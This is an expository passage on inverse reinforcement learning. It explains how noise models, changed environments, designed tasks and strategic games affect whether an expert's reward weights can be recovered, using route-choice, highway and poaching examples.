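Two noise models that researchers have used in practice assign different probabilities to the same paths. In the model that Ziebart and colleagues attribute to Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, the probability of each action is proportional to exp(Q), where Q is the value of taking the action and behaving optimally afterwards. They compare it with their own maximum entropy model on a map with three equally good paths between two places. One path separates from the others at the start, and the other two share a first stretch before dividing.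 The maximum entropy model gives each path a probability of one third, while the action-by-action model gives the separate path one half and the others one quarter each.

Suppose a driver chooses action by action and values the three paths equally. An observer who uses the maximum-entropy model to fit one reward per path will find that the separate path is worth log 2, or about 0.69, more than each of the others. The data determine this figure precisely, even though the driver doesn't prefer that path.

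The Pittsburgh taxi data show that predictive accuracy can distinguish the models only weakly. Ziebart and colleagues fitted each model to a fifth of the usable trips and tested it on the other 7,403. For each test trip, they gave the model the start and destination and compared its predicted route with the driver's.

| Model | Average distance shared with the driver's route | Trips with at least 90% shared |
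|---|---|---|
| Fastest route by expected travel time | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Action-by-action noise, cheapest route | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Maximum entropy predicts best, and Ziebart and colleagues report that the improvements are statistically significant. But the two noise models differ by only about one percentage point in shared distance, and assuming that drivers take the fastest route comes within seven points of the best result. The test is good evidence that the fitted weights help to predict routes, but much weaker evidence that these drivers treat a left turn as equivalent to a particular number of extra seconds.

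If the noise model is wrong, the recovered ratio of weights can be far from the true one. Suppose a driver on the four routes takes the best route nine times in ten and otherwise picks one of the four at random. If C is best, it gets 92.5 per cent of trips and each other route gets 2.5 per cent, so the feature expectations are (0.765, 0.58). This point is inside the attainable set, and the maximum-entropy weights are finite and unique, about (6.39, 6.21), with a ratio of 0.97. The method gives these same weights for every driver of this kind whose true ratio is strictly between 1/3 and 2, whether that ratio is 0.4 or 1.9.

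The individual trips would reveal the problem here, because the driver takes A once in 40 trips but the fitted model gives it a probability of about one in 8,000. An observer who noticed this could replace the exponential model with one that has random lapses. The new model would describe the driver correctly, but the ratio could again be anywhere between 1/3 and 2, because this driver's mistakes don't depend on the weights.

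## Recovered weights in a changed environment

A learner can perform well in the original environment without the expert's weights, but may need them to plan in a new one. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch connect this need to the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 criticism of economic forecasting. Lucas argued that people's decision rules change when their circumstances change, so a pattern estimated under the old circumstances may fail under new ones. A forecaster could use people's rewards to work out their new decisions, but only if those rewards were the right ones.

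### Closing route C

Suppose the driver's true ratio of comfort weight to speed weight is 1.8, so w* = (0.357, 0.643). The driver takes C. A learner who runs the projection algorithm from A gets the weights (0.8, 0.6), a ratio of 0.75, and also takes C. Both weight vectors are fully consistent with the driver's behaviour.

Then route C closes.

| Open route | Value under the true weights | Value under the recovered weights |
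|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.357 | 0.8 |
| D | 0.643 | 0.6 |

The driver switches to D, but the learner switches to B, which the driver values 44 per cent less than D. A learner that had started the algorithm from B or D would have the weights (0.2, 0.2), which make B and D equally good, so its choice would depend on how its planner breaks ties. A learner that had kept only the policy "take C" would have no instruction to follow.

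Many other changes are harmless. The next table shows the best route for each ratio from 1/3 to 2, the range consistent with a driver taking C.

| Change | Best route afterwards |
|---|---|
| A, B or D closes | C for every ratio |
| A new route opens at (0.5, 0.5) | C for every ratio |
| A new route opens at (0.9, 0.8) | the new route for every ratio |
| A new route opens at (0.9, 0.4) | the new route below 1/2, C above |
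| C closes | B below 1, D above |

In the first three rows, any weights in the range lead to the right route. Non-uniqueness causes a problem only when the change makes vectors in the consistent set lead to different actions. A learner with the whole set can check for this before acting, which is impossible with a single vector.

A learner who knows the range but can't ask the driver could also hedge by mixing routes. If the weights add up to 1, always taking B could give the driver up to 0.33 less reward than the best open route, and always taking D could give up to 0.5 less. Taking B on 60 per cent of trips and D on the rest limits the expected loss to 0.2, and no other mixture has a lower limit. This mixture also happens to be the closest the learner can now get to the driver's old feature expectations.

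### What the driver's new choice reveals

The closure also helps an observer narrow down the driver's weights. With C closed, a driver who likes both features takes D only if comfort has at least as much weight as speed. Seeing the driver take D therefore narrows the ratio of comfort weight to speed weight from between 1/3 and 2 to between 1 and 2, while seeing the driver take B would have narrowed it to between 1/3 and 1. The observer would have learned nothing if A had closed instead, because the driver would make the same choice at every ratio between 1/3 and 2.

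An observer who can design the routes can narrow the range of possible ratios further. Suppose the driver has to choose between B and a less comfortable version of D at (0, 0.667). The driver takes this version of D only if the ratio is at least 1.5. The driver in the example takes it, so the ratio is between 1.5 and 2. Lowering the comfort to 0.571 in the next test splits this range at 1.75, and lowering it to 0.533 in a third test splits the remaining range at 1.875. The driver's choices in these two tests show that the ratio is between 1.75 and 1.875. Each test halves the range, so seven tests after the closure of C make it narrower than 0.01.

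This works because the driver never makes mistakes and keeps the same weights throughout. If the driver starts to care more about comfort after a long detour, the tests combine two sets of weights, and the range may exclude both true ratios.

### Two environments and a noisy expert

Two environments can determine the reward without any narrowing of ranges if the expert makes mistakes in a particular way. Cao and colleagues study an expert who maximises reward plus λ times the entropy of each choice, as in maximum entropy methods. They assume the observer knows λ, the discount factor γ, the transition probabilities T and the exact probability π(a | s) that the expert takes action a in state s.

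In a single environment, these facts determine the reward only up to potential shaping. Each set of state values v(s) gives one reward that fits:

f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ · (expected v of the next state).

The choices show how attractive each action is overall, but not how much of that comes from its immediate reward and how much from the states it leads to.

A second environment with the same reward but different transitions or a different discount factor separates the two. There are now two expressions for f(s, a), one with values v and one with values ṽ, which must be equal for every state and action. With a hundred states and three actions, that gives 300 linear equations in 200 unknowns.

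More equations than unknowns aren't always enough, so Cao and colleagues state an exact condition. Two environments are "value-distinguishing" if the equation

w(s) − γ · (expected w of the next state) = w̃(s) − γ̃ · (expected w̃ of the next state), for every s and a,

where w and w̃ are here any two functions of the state, has only solutions in which at least one of the functions is constant. The tilde marks the second environment, with its own discount factor and transitions. Under this condition, either no reward fits both sets of choices or the reward is unique up to an added constant. The condition fails when, for example, the driver's actions have no influence on the next state in either environment.

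For example, the driver on the two-lane road from the previous section has γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, and moves right from the left lane half the time. The two anchors gave two rewards that fit this behavior. Under the first, where staying in a lane has reward 0, the immediate reward for moving right is 4.23 higher than for staying left. Under the second, where changing lanes has reward 0, it is 0.43 lower.

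Suppose a second driver has the same reward but a discount factor of 0, and so considers only the current step. This driver would move right from the left lane 99 per cent of the time under the first reward and 39 per cent of the time under the second.

If we observe moves to the right 39 per cent of the time, moving right must be worth 0.43 less than staying left. We know from the first driver's choices that this difference equals 0.9 times the gap between the lanes' values (left minus right). The left lane's value is therefore 0.48 lower than the right lane's, which gives us the second reward up to an added constant. We can check this against the second driver's choices in the right lane, where they should stay 72 per cent of the time. If they stay 90 per cent of the time instead, the two drivers don't share a reward of this kind.

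The constant stays unknown because it doesn't affect any choice, and fixing the unit of reward requires knowing λ. In Abbeel and Ng's highway example, even a perfect application of the theorem would therefore determine only the differences between the five position weights.

Errors in the estimated probabilities matter too. Cao and colleagues warn that the equations must be well conditioned, meaning that small errors in the data cause only small errors in the solution. Suppose we solve for the two lanes' values using the choices in the left lane and the probability of staying in the right lane. An error of 0.01 in the logarithm of that probability changes the estimated difference in value by about 0.01 if the discount factors are 0.9 and 0.5, but by 0.89 if they are 0.9 and 0.89. Both pairs satisfy the theorem, but the second is too sensitive to error to be useful in practice.

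A deadline can serve the same purpose as a second environment. If the trip ends after a known number of steps, the last choice depends only on the immediate reward and any known final reward, while earlier choices also depend on the future. Cao and colleagues prove that observing choices under a deadline identifies the reward up to a constant if the reward doesn't change over time and the actions lead to sufficiently varied patterns of state visits. When each action has only one possible outcome, these conditions are sufficient: the driver can remain in the starting state, can reach every other state from it within d steps, and has at least d + 1 choices to make. On the two-lane road, trips with two choices are long enough. The observer has to watch many such trips, because each one shows only a few choices.

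All these results depend on the noise model. If the expert always takes the best route, the second environment adds inequalities instead of equations, so closing C still left every ratio from 1 to 2 possible.

### A sequence of tasks

Amin and colleagues study an expert who makes no mistakes but faces many tasks. The expert has a fixed reward θ* for each state, between −1 and 1, that the learner doesn't know. Each task adds a reward R that the learner does know, and the expert maximises θ* + R. In their example of a self-driving car, R rewards parallel parking and θ* covers courtesy to other road users. A car given only R might park successfully while blocking in the cars next to it.

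If the learner can design the tasks, it needs very few. The learner picks a reference state that the person cannot leave and whose total reward is 0. In every other state, the person can stay forever or move to the reference state. The person stays if θ*(s) + R(s) is positive and leaves if it is negative. The learner then changes R(s) so that the person's next choice halves the remaining range for θ*(s), just as the choice between B and a less comfortable D split the range of ratios.

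Each demonstration shows the person's choice in every state, so the number of tasks needed to estimate every state's reward to within ε grows with log(1/ε) and doesn't depend on the number of states. Seven tasks are enough for an error of at most 0.01. The known reward R also fixes the scale, if the person values a unit of R as much as a unit of θ*. The result requires more control over the person's surroundings than is possible in a setting like motorway driving, where nobody can rebuild the road so that a driver can remain in any one situation forever.

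In a second version, the learner doesn't choose the tasks. It proposes a policy for each one, and the person demonstrates a better policy only if the proposal falls short of the best by more than ε. Amin and colleagues use an ellipsoid, a stretched ball in the space of weights, to keep track of the possibilities:

1. Start with an ellipsoid that contains every permitted weight vector.
2. In each task, plan with the vector at its centre.
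3. If the person corrects the plan, discard the half of the ellipsoid in which the learner's plan scores higher, relative to the person's, than it does at the centre.
4. Enclose the remaining half in the smallest possible ellipsoid and continue.

Every correction reduces the volume by at least a fixed proportion, and the region close to θ* always survives. With d features, scaled so that the absolute feature totals of any policy add up to at most 1, the number of corrections is at most

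2d(d + 1) · log(4√d/ε).

For ε = 0.1, this is 48 corrections with two features and about 2,420 with fifteen. In the worst case, any algorithm needs a number of corrections at least proportional to d · log(1/ε), so this method needs at most roughly d times as many as the best possible one.

The bound limits the number of mistakes but not the error in the weights. If every task is the original four-route problem, the learner makes no further mistakes after the first demonstration and never learns the ratio. When C closes, a learner with the weights (0.8, 0.6) makes a serious mistake and receives a correction, while a learner with a ratio of 1.1 correctly takes D, receives no correction, and so doesn't learn that the driver's ratio is 1.8. Amin and colleagues can guarantee accurate weights only once no possible task could lead the learner into another mistake, and a learner that doesn't choose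 its tasks can't ensure that it reaches that point.

A learner that can change R but has to keep the same environment can recover the weights only if the policies' feature totals vary in every direction. If some combination of features has the same total under every policy, the learner can't find the weight on that combination by changing R. If the total varies only slightly, the possible error in the weights is correspondingly large.

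When each demonstration is a single trip, a person who starts again from the beginning may never reach the state where the learner went wrong. Amin and colleagues therefore have the person take over from that state, and they combine many corrections before cutting the ellipsoid. The bound on the number of mistakes then grows with 1/ε² as well as with d².

### Weights from one parking lot, one terrain or one highway

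Abbeel and colleagues tested whether learned weights work somewhere new by applying their 2008 algorithm to a robotic car in a parking lot. According to slides on Abbeel and Ng's method presented by Kathy Ge, a driver demonstrates on a "train parking lot", and the algorithm finds weights for a reward that combines the path's curvature and smoothness, its distance from obstacles and its alignment with the lot's main directions. The car then receives a map of a "test parking lot", a starting point and a destination, and plans with the learned weights. The slides present three styles of driving: nice, sloppy and one in which the driver doesn't mind reversing.

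The result is useful for building a car that parks in a chosen style, since a recording of driving in the first lot doesn't directly show how to drive in the second. But the evidence is qualitative, and many different weights can fit the same style. For example, the weights for a driver who doesn't mind reversing may include a small penalty for it or none, and both can lead to the same path.

The same slides describe a four-legged robot whose reward combines 25 features. Its teacher labelled about 20 good footholds and a path for the body on a fairly simple board, and the robot then had to cross other terrains. If the robot climbs unfamiliar stairs using the weights learned from these labels, it has learned something general about good footholds. But each foothold label shows only that one foothold is better than those around it, and many other sets of weights might therefore have taken the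 robot up the same stairs.

In *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010) compared Abbeel and Ng's method with maximum margin planning and their own method, FIRL, in a highway simulation. Their "lawful" expert avoids speeding in the right lane, and their "outlaw" expert avoids speeding near police cars. They published videos of the learned policies on a stretch of highway not used for training, but they don't state whether the results below come from the same stretch. Misprediction is the percentage of cases in which the learned policy's action differs from the expert's. Each cell gives the figure for the lawful expert first, then the figure for the outlaw.

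| Policy | Misprediction | Distance between feature expectations | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0% / 0% | 0 / 0 | 2.410 / 2.375 |
| FIRL | 22.9% / 24.2% | 0.025 / 0.027 | 2.314 / 2.376 |
| Maximum margin planning | 27.0% / 27.2% | 0.111 / 0.096 | 1.068 / 1.056 |
| Abbeel and Ng | 38.6% / 39.3% | 0.202 / 0.164 | 1.054 / 1.055 |
| Random | 42.7% / 41.4% | 0.220 / 0.184 | 1.053 / 1.053 |

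Abbeel and Ng's method did little better than random driving, probably because the learned policy hadn't matched the expert's feature expectations, rather than because the method chose arbitrarily among the weights that fit. The third column shows that the learned policy was almost as far from the expert's feature expectations as the random policy was. The performance guarantee doesn't cover such a policy.

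The features are a likely reason. Levine and colleagues explain that FIRL builds new features by joining the given ones with a logical "and". Suppose the original features record only whether the car is in the right lane and whether it is going fast. A weighted sum of these gives speed the same weight in both lanes, so it can't represent an expert who likes speed in the left lane but dislikes it in the right. Adding a feature for "fast and in the right lane" makes this possible. Levine and colleagues also found that the many irrelevant features in the simulation overwhelmed maximum margin planning. The experiment is therefore good evidence that transfer requires suitable features, but weak evidence about how much harm it does to choose the wrong weight vector from a consistent set.

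A partial match with the expert can be misleading. Levine and colleagues tested a version of maximum margin planning that builds extra features, starting it from a single speed feature. For the lawful expert, its average speed was 2.410, the same as the expert's, and its misprediction rate was 24.1 per cent, close to FIRL's. But the videos showed it sometimes speeding in the right lane, which the lawful expert avoids.

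### Why a successful transfer doesn't identify the weights

Suppose a learner estimates the driver's ratio as 1.1. It takes C when C is open and D when C closes, as the driver does. An experimenter who uses the closure as a test would conclude that the weights transfer perfectly. Then roadworks reduce the comfort of D from 1 to 0.7. The driver, whose ratio is 1.8, still prefers D, now worth 0.45, to B, worth 0.36, but the learner switches to B.

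Passing the first test showed that the learner's ratio and the driver's were both at least 1, but not that they were equal. In general, a successful transfer rules out the weight vectors that would have failed the test, and the remaining ones can still lead to different behavior in a later environment.

How many weight vectors a test eliminates depends on how much the choices in the new environment differ from those in the old one. A second stretch of the same highway, with the same lanes and similar traffic, involves mostly the same decisions, so weights that fit the first stretch will probably work on the second even if they are far from the driver's own. A road without the driver's favourite option is a much harder test.

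Learned weights that work in every possible task, including tasks with any known reward added, are as good as the expert's, because Amin and colleagues' result on equivalent rewards then leaves only a constant undetermined. But experiments cover only a few environments. The learned weights are adequate for planning in those environments, but the claim that they are the expert's trade-offs needs separate support.

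### Aiming for less than the exact weights

Since exact recovery is often impossible, some researchers aim for a result that a learner can achieve. One option is to report the whole set of rewards that fit, as Kim and colleagues do for imperfect demonstrators. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) cites similar work on games by Liao and colleagues (2025), Freihaut and Ramponi (2026) and Barbara and colleagues (2026). These researchers measure success by the Hausdorff distance between the true set and the estimated one, which is small only if every reward in each set is close to some reward in the other. For the driver who takes C, this approach would report ratios from 1/3 to 2, and a planner could see that the closure of C requires another observation.

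Bergerault and colleagues instead want a reward that is accurate enough for the decisions someone will base on it. In their games, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds. The leader doesn't know the follower's reward, so it estimates the reward from past responses and picks the strategy that would be best if the estimate were right. They judge the estimate by how much worse this strategy is for the leader than the truly best one, and don't require it to equal the follower's reward. They call a reward that passes this test strategically identifiable.

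Their main application is wildlife protection, with rangers as leader and a poacher as follower. Suppose the rangers patrol each of two sites half the time. One poacher gains 4 at an unguarded site and loses 2 at a guarded one. Another gains 2 at an unguarded site and loses nothing at a guarded one. Each site is worth 1 on average to both poachers, so both visit the two sites equally often, and the rangers can't tell which poacher they face however long they watch.

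Now the rangers spend 75 per cent of their time at the first site. The first poacher then values the second site 3 units more than the first site, while the second poacher values it only 1 unit more. If a poacher's odds of choosing a site grow by a factor of e with each extra unit of reward, the first poacher goes to the second site 95 per cent of the time and the second poacher 73 per cent of the time. Rangers who had only used the even patrol couldn't have predicted which response they would get.

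Bergerault and colleagues prove that this problem can make even their weaker goal unachievable. For some games, no algorithm can guarantee a loss below a certain positive level with probability above one half, no matter which fixed strategy the leader uses while observing or how much data the algorithm has. This holds even though the follower is noisy in exactly the way the model assumes.

The proposed solution is for the leader to vary its strategy deliberately. At each step, the algorithm estimates the follower's weights by maximum likelihood, then chooses the strategy whose response should most reduce the remaining uncertainty. After K rounds, the leader's loss is at most proportional to 1/√K, apart from logarithmic factors, so four times as many observations halve the bound. No algorithm can improve on this rate in the worst case. Because a follower who almost never errs reveals little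 about its weights, the guarantee requires a preliminary phase whose length grows exponentially with the size of the weights and with how consistently the follower picks the better option.

In simulations of the poaching problem, averaged over 50 runs, this algorithm matched or outperformed all the alternatives. Some of these learned from a fixed expert at a known equilibrium of the game, information that real rangers wouldn't have. The theory covers games in which each side makes a single decision, and Bergerault and colleagues leave games with many steps as an open problem.
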